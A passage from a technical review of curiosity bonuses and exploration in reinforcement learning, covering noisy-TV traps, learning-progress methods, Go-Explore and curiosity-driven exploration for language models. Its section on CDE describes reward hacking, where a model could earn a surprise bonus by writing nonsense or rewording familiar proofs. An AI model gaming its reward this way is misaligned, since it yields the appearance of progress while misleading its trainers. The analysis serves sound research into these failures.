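where $K$ is the number of models and $\bar f$ is their average prediction. If five models put the chance of heads at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the variance is 0.02. After 100 flips, half of them heads, models that trained on resamples of those flips would typically have a variance of about 0.0025. For a nearly fair coin, information gain is approximately twice this variance, or 0.005, which matches the table. Disagreement therefore fades at the coin although no model can predict the next flip.

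The formula for the disagreement bonus does not include the next observation, so an agent can calculate the bonus before it acts, whereas ICM can calculate its bonus only after the agent reaches the next state. Sekar and colleagues used this property in Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a world model and plans inside it towards states where it expects its five predictors to disagree. In tests on 20 simulated control tasks, after exploring without any task reward, Plan2Explore came close to the performance of an agent that had received rewards throughout.

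Disagreement between models only approximates information gain. The derivation in Sekar and colleagues' paper assumes that every prediction is equally noisy, and it uses five models to represent all possible models. If all five make the same wrong prediction, the bonus is zero even though the agent still has something to learn.

### Why a bonus can fade too quickly

Bellemare and colleagues proved that for a broad class of density models, information gain is never larger than $1/\hat N$. In the coin example, information gain after 100 flips is 0.005, while $1/\hat N$ is 0.020 and the count bonus $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is 0.14. Bellemare and colleagues combined this bound with Kolter and Ng's earlier result that a bonus no larger than a fixed multiple of $1/N$ cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour. An agent with such a bonus may settle on a mediocre option before trying the alternatives often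 enough.

Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a bonus that fades quickly lets the agent leave the coin sooner but may also let it leave a promising place where the reward is rare. The proof concerns agents that collect information gain one step at a time. Bellemare and colleagues cite work by Orseau and others showing that an agent that maximises the sum of its future information gains behaves optimally, but planning that far ahead is seldom practical.

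### Earlier error minus present error

Learning progress is the error of an older model minus the error of the current one:

$$LP = L(\text{old model}) - L(\text{new model}).$$

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) expressed the same idea in terms of data compression. An agent earns reward when it finds a regularity that lets it store its past observations in less space. In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan gave a robot a drive to maximise learning progress. The robot spent its time first on easy situations and then on harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

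Lopes, Lang and colleagues, in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, show how to calculate learning progress in a small environment. For each state and action, the agent stores every result so far. It fits one model to all the results and another to all except the last few, then compares how well the two predict results held back from training. If the latest results made little difference to the predictions, the agent has no further reason to explore there.

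Lopes and colleagues use the change in error because the level also includes the world's randomness, which the agent does not know in advance. For a fair coin, the expected error after a large number $n$ of flips is about $0.693 + 1/(2n)$, so one more flip reduces it by about $1/(2n^2)$. After 100 flips, that reduction is 0.00005, a hundredth of the information gain.

Learning progress can also be negative. Suppose a learner starts by giving a fair coin a probability of one half for heads, which is right by luck. After one head, the estimate rises to two thirds, and the expected error increases from 0.693 to 0.752. The learner has gained 0.193 nats of information but now predicts worse. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) distinguishes learning progress from the amount of learning, which ignores the sign of the change. Ten and colleagues' monster study also used a measure that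 ignores the sign. Such a measure can reward an agent for getting worse.

In a video game, an agent cannot keep a separate record for every screen, so it must judge progress with one large model that is always changing. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that this difficulty had limited learning progress and information gain to fairly simple settings. They describe novelty as a substitute that avoids the problem but does not always match expected progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) defines progress as the total improvement on all the learnable transitions an agent has experienced so far. Computing this directly would require testing the model on the agent's whole history after every update, so the paper develops a more tractable version.

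### Novelty over a lifetime and within an episode

Agents usually learn over many episodes, such as separate plays of a game. All the bonuses above depend on the agent's experience from every episode so far, so once an agent has learned a room thoroughly, it gets little bonus for visiting that room in any later episode. An episodic bonus depends only on the current episode. In *Never Give Up* (2020), the agent empties a memory of visited states at the start of each episode and gets a larger bonus for states that are less like those in the memory. It can therefore get a bonus for the same room again in the next episode, which encourages it to pass through the room on the way to somewhere new.

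*Never Give Up* multiplies this episodic bonus by a lifelong factor. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives the formula as

$$r^i_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t,1\},L\},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its running average, and $L$ is a ceiling. A screen with an error three standard deviations above average earns three times the episodic bonus, if the ceiling allows it. The factor never falls below 1, so familiar screens keep their full episodic bonus however long training lasts. By the same token, a coin machine would pay a little at the start of every episode.

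Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, found that episodic bonuses work better when episodes share little structure and lifelong bonuses work better when they share more. A lifelong memory directs the agent to rooms it has neglected if every episode takes place in the same maze, but if the maze changes each time, corridors that look familiar may lead somewhere new. Combining the two bonuses gave more robust results across both kinds of setting.

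Designers must also decide whether the agent should count bonuses it could collect after the current episode ends. Burda and colleagues imagine Alice, a video game player attempting a tricky jump to reach a secret room. If a "game over" meant she could never satisfy her curiosity again, she would be too cautious to try. Their agents explored more rooms when the sum of future bonuses continued past the end of a game. The sum of future points must stop there, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward, lose on purpose and repeat.

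Burda and colleagues trained separate estimates of future points and future bonuses and added them together, which let them discount the two differently. Modirshanechi and colleagues argue in their review that the brain separates the two further, with one policy for seeking information and another for seeking reward. Separate policies would let an agent switch quickly between the two goals, whereas an agent that learns from a single sum has to relearn its behaviour when the relative weight of reward and bonus changes.

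### Montezuma's Revenge and what came after

Most of these methods became known for their results on old Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used pseudo-counts, learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. Two years later, RND averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753, and its best agent often found 22 rooms. The RND agent scored 2,497 when its bonus was removed and 400 when it was replaced with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen.

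The last comparison is good evidence for the choice of formula, because Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the agent the same. The improvement over pseudo-counts is harder to attribute to the formula, because RND trained on almost 2 billion frames, about twenty times as many as the run that scored 6,600. RND also failed at Pitfall!, scoring −3 points against a human average of 6,464.

Burda and colleagues found that RND handled short-term choices well, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on other doors for an immediate reward, which the agent rarely did. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous moments were rare in its experience and so still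 produced a bonus.

These scores are now of historical interest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes what replaced them. Go-Explore saved interesting states, returned to them and explored from there, assuming it could return reliably. Agent57 built on *Never Give Up* by learning when to explore and when to pursue points, and beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set.

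These bonuses are still used, often as parts of larger systems. *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a driving agent without task rewards, using a bonus for disagreement, and compares this bonus with ICM and RND in the same world model. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a world model supplies a curiosity signal that guides a robot towards images from which its vision system can learn. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) adds a novelty bonus to a prediction-error bonus, so that the total declines in places the agent visits often. The agent explored more efficiently than ICM and RND in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, but had no consistent advantage in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to escape a valley.

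## Tests of artificial agents with noise and other distractions

The formulas predict which bonuses should fade in front of a coin machine or a screen of static, but the approximations engineers use may behave differently. Researchers test this by adding a source of noise to mazes and games and measuring how much less the agents explore. Several remedies that looked robust when first proposed did much worse in later tests.

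### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues put a television in their nine-room maze because they had not seen the trap in their earlier experiments, which included 48 Atari games in which curiosity was the agents' only reward.

The maze experiment tested two surprise bonuses. One measured prediction error on features from a fixed random network, and the other on features trained to identify the agent's own actions. The television delayed agents with either bonus but did not always stop them. Each learning curve averages only three runs, which is enough to show a long delay but not to estimate how often a television traps an agent permanently.

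Researchers have since found similar traps in games without an added television. In Burda and colleagues' study of random network distillation (RND), an agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen went back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so near the boundary the agent could not predict which room it would be in next.

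*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, describes another case in Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a series of mazes. The banks move to random places whenever the player leaves a maze, and dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An agent with a surprise bonus kept leaving, coming back and dropping dynamite.

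### Noise that is always on and noise the agent can trigger

Hou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. State noise occurs whatever the agent does, such as static on a wall that changes at every step. Action-triggered noise occurs only when the agent takes a particular action, such as pressing a button on a remote control.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested noise that an agent can escape by moving to another room. One room of its four-room maze added a random number to the agent's observation at every step. An agent with an RND bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The noise reduced the RND agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

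The same experiment shows how state coverage, a common measure of exploration, can mislead. The random number made each position in the noisy room count as many different states. The RND agent covered 91% of all states and the other agent 36%, so the more distracted agent looked like the better explorer.

Action-triggered noise is harder to escape because the agent can trigger it anywhere. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in a small gridworld an action that only scrambled about half of the next observation. Agents with a plain surprise bonus or RND then visited far fewer states. Hou and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in a three-dimensional maze, and the action-triggered kind harmed most methods more.

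The two kinds can overlap. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that randomly repeated actions cannot trap an agent, because the repeats happen whatever the agent chooses. But the agent in Montezuma's Revenge could choose where to stand, and it stayed where a repeat made the most difference to what it saw next.

### Controllable features and disagreeing models

Features trained to reveal the agent's actions keep any static the agent triggers, because that static is one of the clearest signs of which action the agent just took. Mavor-Parker and colleagues confirmed this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The bonus based on these features failed, as did RND.

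Disagreement between several models fades at a coin machine. It also faded in the gridworld, where the agents explored well with or without the noise. The agents did much worse in the two video games, and in Mario, random pixels distracted them more than photographs did.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the method fails when the trap contains many new states. This is probably because the models must predict what follows each random picture. Each picture is unlike any they have trained on, so they keep disagreeing about what comes next.

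### Subtracting predicted randomness

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy is to have the agent predict how unpredictable each observation will be. One part of the network predicts the next frame and another predicts the variance of each pixel. The bonus is

$$r^i = \lVert s-\hat s\rVert^2 - k\,\hat v,$$

where $s$ is the actual frame, $\hat s$ the predicted frame, $\hat v$ the total predicted variance and $k$ a weight. If a pixel is 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. Once the network predicts a variance of 0.25 and $k$ is 1, the pixel pays nothing. A pixel that follows a rule the agent has not yet learned may produce the same error, but it still pays if the predicted variance is low.

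The remedy worked in both video games and in the gridworld, where the noise hardly affected the number of states visited. But when the video games had no noise, agents with RND or controllable features did better than agents with the remedy. The variance estimates may also be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent most needs them.

The method is sensitive to one setting in particular, which determines how readily the network predicts high variance. For each pixel, training minimises

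$$\frac{e^2}{v} + \lambda\ln v,$$

where $e$ is the error, $v$ the predicted variance and $\lambda$ the setting. The minimum is at the average squared error divided by $\lambda$, so the prediction is correct when $\lambda$ is 1 and ten times too high when it is 0.1. Yet in the gridworld, agents facing the noise found 92 new states with a setting of 0.1 and only 5 with a setting of 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used 0.1 and raised any negative bonus to zero, which limited the effect of overestimating the variance. A designer who used the theoretically correct value would have concluded that the remedy fails.

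Similarly, the bonus in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) is the current prediction error for a transition minus an estimate of what that error will be when training is complete. A second network, the critic, learns to make this estimate. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a grid of 900 cells, half of which always showed the same pattern while the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. They measured the model's final error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

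| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Reduction in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

RND performed very badly when given the pixels but better than random movement when given only the agent's position, so the input mattered more than the formula. The simplest version of learning progress, the reduction in error after one update, did worse than random movement because it is a very noisy estimate. The result for visit counts is puzzling because they also use the agent's position and should not favour the random half. This suggests that implementation details affected the ranking.

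### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues use a second network to make learning progress less noisy. They cite Ten and colleagues' study of monster families as inspiration, although many people in that study spent a good deal of time on the random family. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains two networks:

- The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
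- The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update, given the same observation and action.

The bonus is the logarithm of the error that the error model predicted minus the logarithm of the dynamics model's current error. If the predicted error was 0.08 and the current error is 0.04, the bonus is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. For static, the error is about 0.25 both before and after the update, so the bonus is close to zero. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 0.0008 to 0.0004 also gives a bonus of 0.69, so the agent can be rewarded for tiny refinements to something it already predicts well.

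Hou and colleagues prove a theorem that links this bonus to information gain. It assumes that observations equal a predictable part plus independent, normally distributed noise, and that the data favour one model over another only through their average squared errors. It also assumes that the updated model fits the data at least as well as a typical plausible model does. Under these conditions,

$$r^i \ge \frac{IG}{c},$$

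where $IG$ is the information gain and $c$ is a positive constant. With one further condition, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The paper calls the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof establishes only a minimum bonus for a given gain. If $c$ is 1, the theorem allows a bonus of 3 for an information gain of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.5 for a gain of 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will not overlook something informative, but the bonus for noise could still be large. The theorem also averages over all the models the agent might have had, while the algorithm averages the past errors of a single model. The case for LPM therefore depends mainly on experiments.

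In one test, each method had to explore the valley in the mountain car task. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control, and setting it above zero froze the car and produced a random observation.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
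| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Episodic, by temporal distance | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Subtracting predicted randomness | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Episodic, by a learned metric | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but it covered much less than the ensemble without noise and only six points more with it. Each method was run five times, and LPM's results under noise varied widely (±14.6). If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the six-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about seven. If the averages are accurate, a designer should prefer LPM to the ensemble in this task only if the chance of such noise is above 71%.

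Some of the losses may come from having less time to explore rather than from attraction to noise, because a policy that set the extra control at random would freeze the car about half the time.

The evidence from the three-dimensional maze is stronger. The maze had 2,176 places to visit, and the agents received colour images. LPM reached the most places in both noisy conditions: 1,434 with a noisy wall and 1,340 when standing idle triggered a random photograph. Without noise, a bonus based on temporal distance did slightly better. Across the three conditions, LPM reached an average of 7.6% more places than the next-best method.

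LPM also had the highest score in four of six comparisons on Atari games. When idle actions triggered photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. None of these three games is among the seven Atari games with rare rewards that Burda and colleagues list as hard to explore, so points from the game may have helped keep the agent on task. Montezuma's Revenge is on that list. LPM reached a meaningful score in it within 20 million steps, less than half as many as RND needed, but this version of the game had no added noise.

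### Which remedy leads in 2026

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) published the broadest of the recent comparisons in *CIG*, testing seven bonuses on twelve tasks in gridworlds and simulated robotics. Five of the tasks had action-triggered noise. Every agent learned a world model and planned about 15 steps ahead inside it, and the agents differed only in their bonus.

The Conditional Information Gain (CIG) bonus starts from the disagreement between five models, as Plan2Explore does, then subtracts whatever the earlier steps of the same plan would already reveal. Suppose a plan has two steps, each with a disagreement of 1, and the method adds 0.1 to each to allow for noise. If the two disagreements are unrelated, the second step counts for 1.1, as much as the first. If the models disagree in exactly the same way at both steps, the method subtracts $1^2/1.1$, or 0.91, and the second step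 counts for only 0.19. The bonus is the logarithm of this number, so an agent gains little by planning to test the same uncertainty repeatedly.

In the three noisy gridworlds, only agents using CIG or Plan2Explore still reached the goal with any frequency, and those using CIG reached it more often. With the other five bonuses, including RND and the one based on controllable features, agents almost stopped reaching it. A simulated four-legged robot using CIG also explored nearly as much of a maze with noise as without it.

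CIG did not perform best in every test. In one gridworld without noise, a bonus for visiting widely spread states led to about twice as many successes as CIG, but performance with that bonus collapsed when Joseph and colleagues added noise. In a noisy button puzzle, Plan2Explore combined with an episodic bonus performed best, and the researchers could not explain why.

Disagreement between models therefore has the best record in the 2026 comparisons, and CIG is its strongest version, at least for agents that plan over short distances in a learned world model and have enough compute to run several predictors. These agents measure disagreement on the world model's compressed description of the scene, which may be why they avoided the trouble that ensembles had with raw video frames.

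The evidence for LPM is better for an agent that learns directly from images and lacks the computing resources for an ensemble. Joseph and colleagues did not include LPM or the subtraction of predicted randomness, so no test has compared the two leading methods.

Other recent work uses noise that arises from the task itself. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) trained agents in chains of two to six rooms where they could see only what was in front of them. Turning revealed things the agents could not have predicted, so they kept receiving the surprise bonus for turning. The problem grew with the number of rooms, and with six rooms, agents with the bonus did almost no better than agents without it.

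Blad and colleagues replaced the prediction error with a measure of how the network's weights change. Each observation pushes the weights in some direction. When there is something to learn, successive pushes tend to point the same way, while pushes from noise point in different directions and cancel out. The new bonus is high when an observation affects weights that have been moving consistently. In an experiment with 50 runs per condition, agents with this bonus still solved the six-room task. In a separate test of image labels with varying amounts of randomness, the new measure avoided the distraction but did not speed up learning. It only matched choosing at random, while prediction error did 23% worse.

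*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that another method, which learns how states follow one another in time, covered a grid of 256 by 256 cells despite a noisy region. This coverage is encouraging, but the method may still have spent a lot of time in the noisy cells.

### Losing the frontier

Even an agent that ignores noise perfectly can explore badly. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe two other failures, which they call detachment and derailment.

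Detachment means losing track of a promising place to explore from. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors, explores half of the left one and then happens to go right. It has already used up the bonus in the first half of the left corridor, and by the time it finishes the right one, its network may have forgotten how to get back to where it stopped. The unexplored half still offers a bonus, but there is none left near the start to lead the agent towards it.

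Derailment happens when an agent fails to return to a promising place because it explores on the way. If the route takes 100 correct moves and the agent has a 5% chance at each step of making a random move that ruins the attempt, it will arrive only about 0.6% of the time.

Ecoffet and colleagues' algorithm, Go-Explore, prevents detachment by keeping an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each. It prevents derailment by returning to one of these places before exploring. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, compares this to lighting a house one room at a time, always starting from rooms that are already lit. The algorithm groups similar screens into cells to keep the archive manageable. In a later phase, it practises the best routes with random disturbances until it can follow them reliably.

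Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about four times the previous best. In Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules, it averaged 6,954 points, slightly above the human average. A test with a simulated robot arm compared Go-Explore more directly with a curiosity bonus. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. Go-Explore soon found ways to reach all four. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells never earned the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It received a bonus for touching the object but did not learn to grasp it reliably.

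Go-Explore had an advantage in this comparison because it returned to earlier places by restoring a saved state of the simulator, while the other agent had to get back by its own skill. A robot in a real kitchen cannot restore a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that returns by its own actions. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested part of the idea separately, by running the same algorithm with and without exploration after reaching a goal. Agents reached more diverse states when they kept exploring.

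An archive does not solve the noisy TV problem. If each random picture on a screen looked different enough to count as a new cell, the archive would fill up with pictures.

### Bonuses that pull against the task

Even a bonus that works as intended can reduce the reward an agent gets from its task. In Blad and colleagues' two-room task, agents could find the goal without help, and those with a surprise bonus ended up doing slightly worse than those with none. One mathematical form of bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most intrinsic rewards do not ensure this kind of consistency with the task, and that performance depends heavily on the weight of the bonus. The best weight varies between environments and even between stages of training.

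A bonus can also attract an agent to danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues' RND agent jumped over the skull, moved in and out between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. In their earlier study, agents with only a surprise bonus learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the familiar start of the game. The same bonus would encourage dying if it led somewhere new.

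Resistance to noise does not make an agent more careful. Hou and colleagues tested several bonuses in a gridworld where stepping into lava is fatal. LPM and the bonus based on controllable features did about equally well, and better than the rest, even though noise harmed the controllable-features bonus most in mountain car.

The benefit of a bonus also varies greatly between games. Burda and colleagues tested RND on six games known to be hard to explore and compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus.

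| Game | No bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND clearly helped in three of the six games and made little or no difference in the others. Exploration is the main obstacle in all six, so the benefit should be smaller still in games with frequent rewards. In an earlier study by Burda and colleagues, agents driven only by curiosity scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of Atari games, depending on the features used to compute the curiosity reward. The researchers think curiosity works so well in games partly because designers place rewards where a curious player will go. Nobody lays out a warehouse or a hospital that way, so these scores may overstate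 how useful a curiosity bonus would be there.

### How far to trust these tests

In most of these tests, the experimenters added the noise, usually by giving the agent an action that had no other purpose than to produce it. This makes the effect of noise easy to measure but leaves out the most likely distractions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot that watches other robots without understanding their goals. The other robots' movements would be partly predictable, unlike static, and the watching robot would have to decide when to stop. The natural traps in Bank Heist and in Blad and colleagues' rooms are closer to this problem.

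Many of the comparisons use five runs, which is often too few to establish differences of the size reported. When Burda and colleagues repeated one of their RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge with ten runs instead of five, the results were very different. They attribute this mainly to a few early choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, which can determine a run's score.

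The studies also tuned methods differently. In the gridworld, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tuned each rival method separately, with and without noise. Joseph and colleagues ran the rivals with the settings from their original papers, which were chosen for other tasks. Noise barely affected the method that subtracts predicted randomness in its inventors' gridworld, but cut its coverage by 60% in Hou and colleagues' mountain car. Tuning may explain the difference. The method also did poorly in the mountain car without noise, which suggests that the settings did not suit the task.

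LPM, CIG, Curiosity-Critic, and the measure from Blad and colleagues each did well in experiments run by the people who proposed them. In a fairer test, an independent team would give every method the same tuning budget and tune none of them on the noise used in the final test.

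## Choosing what is worth exploring in language-model agents

Language models have an exploration problem much like that of agents in mazes and games, but with far more options, because they can write almost anything instead of choosing among a few moves at each step. Even a model that ignored noise perfectly would have far more learnable tasks than it could ever try, so its designers also need a way to judge which tasks are worth the effort.

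### How training on right answers narrows a model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. A common training algorithm, GRPO, then scores each solution relative to the rest of its group:

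$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes solutions like the right ones more likely and solutions like the wrong ones less likely.

If both right solutions happened to use algebra, the model will try algebra more often next time, and other approaches will have fewer chances to succeed. After many rounds, nearly every attempt may look alike. Researchers call this entropy collapse, because the entropy of the model's choice of next word falls sharply. On a problem that doesn't suit the model's usual approach, all eight attempts then fail, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

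The obvious remedy is a bonus for rare solutions, but rarity is hard to measure in text. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried summarising each solution as a list of numbers, turning the list into a short code and counting how often each code came up. Most solutions got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts could not distinguish different lines of reasoning.

### A bonus for unlikely solutions

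Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), the method that Dai and colleagues developed instead, measures how unlikely a solution is according to the model that wrote it. For a solution of $T$ words or word fragments $o_1,\dots,o_T$ to a question $q$, the curiosity signal is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to each word after the question and the words before it. This is a form of surprise, but at the model's own output and not at the environment. If the model gave every word a probability of 0.9, $B$ is 0.11, and if it gave every word 0.5, $B$ is 0.69.

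The method then adds a capped version of this signal to the reward for the answer:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right).$$

The weight $\omega$ usually shrinks during training, $\alpha$ scales the signal, and $\kappa$ sets the cap as a fraction of the original reward. The table uses $\omega = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Solution | Probability of each word | $B$ | Reward with bonus |
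|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Right, unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, nearly random words | 0.001 | 6.91 | −0.50 |

An unfamiliar solution that works gets the highest reward, and a confident mistake gets the lowest. Dai and colleagues prove that when a model is trained with the bonus, less likely correct solutions gain more probability in relative terms than more likely ones, while among wrong solutions, the more likely ones lose more.

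They tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with four sets of mathematics problems. The untrained model averaged 9.2%. Ordinary training raised this to 48.2% and training with the bonus to 50.6%, so the bonus accounts for about 6% of the total improvement. On the AIME, a hard American school competition, the bonus raised accuracy from about 21% to about 23.5%. It had a larger effect on the share of the 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in sixteen attempts, which rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, as expected if the model was trying a wider range of approaches. However, this is a gain of only about two problems, because each year's AIME has 30.

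The bonus helped only when its weight fell over time. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. A gradual decline gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on its shape, and a strong early bonus that dropped abruptly gave 50.6%.

The bonus also kept the model's confidence informative. Early in ordinary training, the model gave higher probabilities to its right solutions than to its wrong ones, but this difference eventually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training. For users who can't check an answer, this may matter more than solving two extra competition problems.

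### Odd wording as a noisy TV

For a language model, the equivalent of static is a string of unlikely words. There are endlessly many such strings, so a model rewarded only with $B$ could collect it forever by writing nonsense. Dai and colleagues call this reward hacking and introduced the cap to prevent it. In the table, nearly random words earn no more than a moderately unfamiliar solution, and a wrong answer always gets a negative reward.

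The cap limits the problem but does not remove it. The program checks only the final answer, and the bonus does not distinguish new ideas from new wording, so a model could present a familiar proof in unusual words and earn 1.50 instead of 1.11.

Problems that the model never solves are a greater concern. Suppose all eight solutions are wrong, and the four familiar ones get a reward of −0.89 while the four odd ones get −0.50. If the bonus is included in the reward before GRPO compares the solutions, as the formula suggests, dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into scores of −1 and 1. The model then learns to prefer the odd solutions as strongly as if they had been right. Pushing a model away from an approach that always fails can be useful, but here the bonus pushes it towards whatever is odd. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, their bonus would be capped at zero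 and the effect would disappear. Shrinking the bonus's weight would not help, because the division would magnify any bonus that remained.

CDE has a second version that depends less on wording. It trains several predictors, each on a different sample of past attempts, to estimate whether a partly written solution will end in a right answer, and gives a bonus where they disagree. This resembles the disagreement bonuses for agents in games, except that the predictors forecast success rather than the next observation. Odd phrasing stops earning a bonus once the predictors have learned that it doesn't affect the answer. Their disagreement fell steadily during training and was larger on problems from outside the training set. With a different training algorithm, PPO, the average rose from 46.5% without the bonus to 46.6% with two predictors and 48.5% with four. Increasing the number of predictors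 to sixteen added almost nothing more.

### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

CDE encourages variety within problems that people have already chosen. An agent that sets its own goals must also decide which ones to practise. Learning progress is an attractive guide, but an agent with thousands of goals may never attempt most of them, so it would have no record of progress on those.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, tackle this by having a language model predict its own competence. They train one copy of the model to act and another to take the description of a goal and estimate the chance that the agent will achieve it. The system works in a loop:

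1. The agent selects a goal and attempts it.
2. The outcome trains the acting copy through reinforcement learning.
3. The predicting copy trains on the most recent goals and outcomes.
4. The system compares the current prediction for each goal with that of an older saved version. The size of the difference is the estimated learning progress.
5. The agent selects its next goal, usually in proportion to that estimate and otherwise at random.

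Suppose the estimated chance of success rose from 0.4 to 0.6 for one goal and from 0.9 to 0.95 for another, and stayed at zero for a third. The progress estimates are then 0.2, 0.05 and 0. By the end of training, one choice in five is random, so an agent with only these three goals would pick them about 71%, 23% and 7% of the time. The progress estimate ignores the sign of the change, so the agent also returns to goals it is getting worse at. This would be a fault in a reward, but it is useful in a practice schedule because the agent can relearn what it is forgetting.

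The language model matters most in step 3. It represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so success at one goal also raises the predicted chance of success at similar goals, including ones the agent has never tried. This helps reduce the bias against new topics in simpler measures of progress. Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they froze the predictor's language model, so the model apparently has to learn from experience which goals are alike for this agent, beyond what their descriptions suggest.

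MAGELLAN was compared with four other ways to estimate progress in Little-Zoo, a text environment whose goals fall into hidden families based on common sense.

| Method | How it estimates progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing | Stops regularly to test every goal | Cost grows with the number of goals |
| Full testing by group | Tests a sample from each group of goals | An expert must define the groups |
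| Practice record | Uses past attempts at the same goal | Misses improvement gained by practising other goals |
| Practice record by group | Uses past attempts at any goal in the group | An expert must define the groups |
| MAGELLAN | Generalises from attempts at similar goals | Depends on finding the right similarities |

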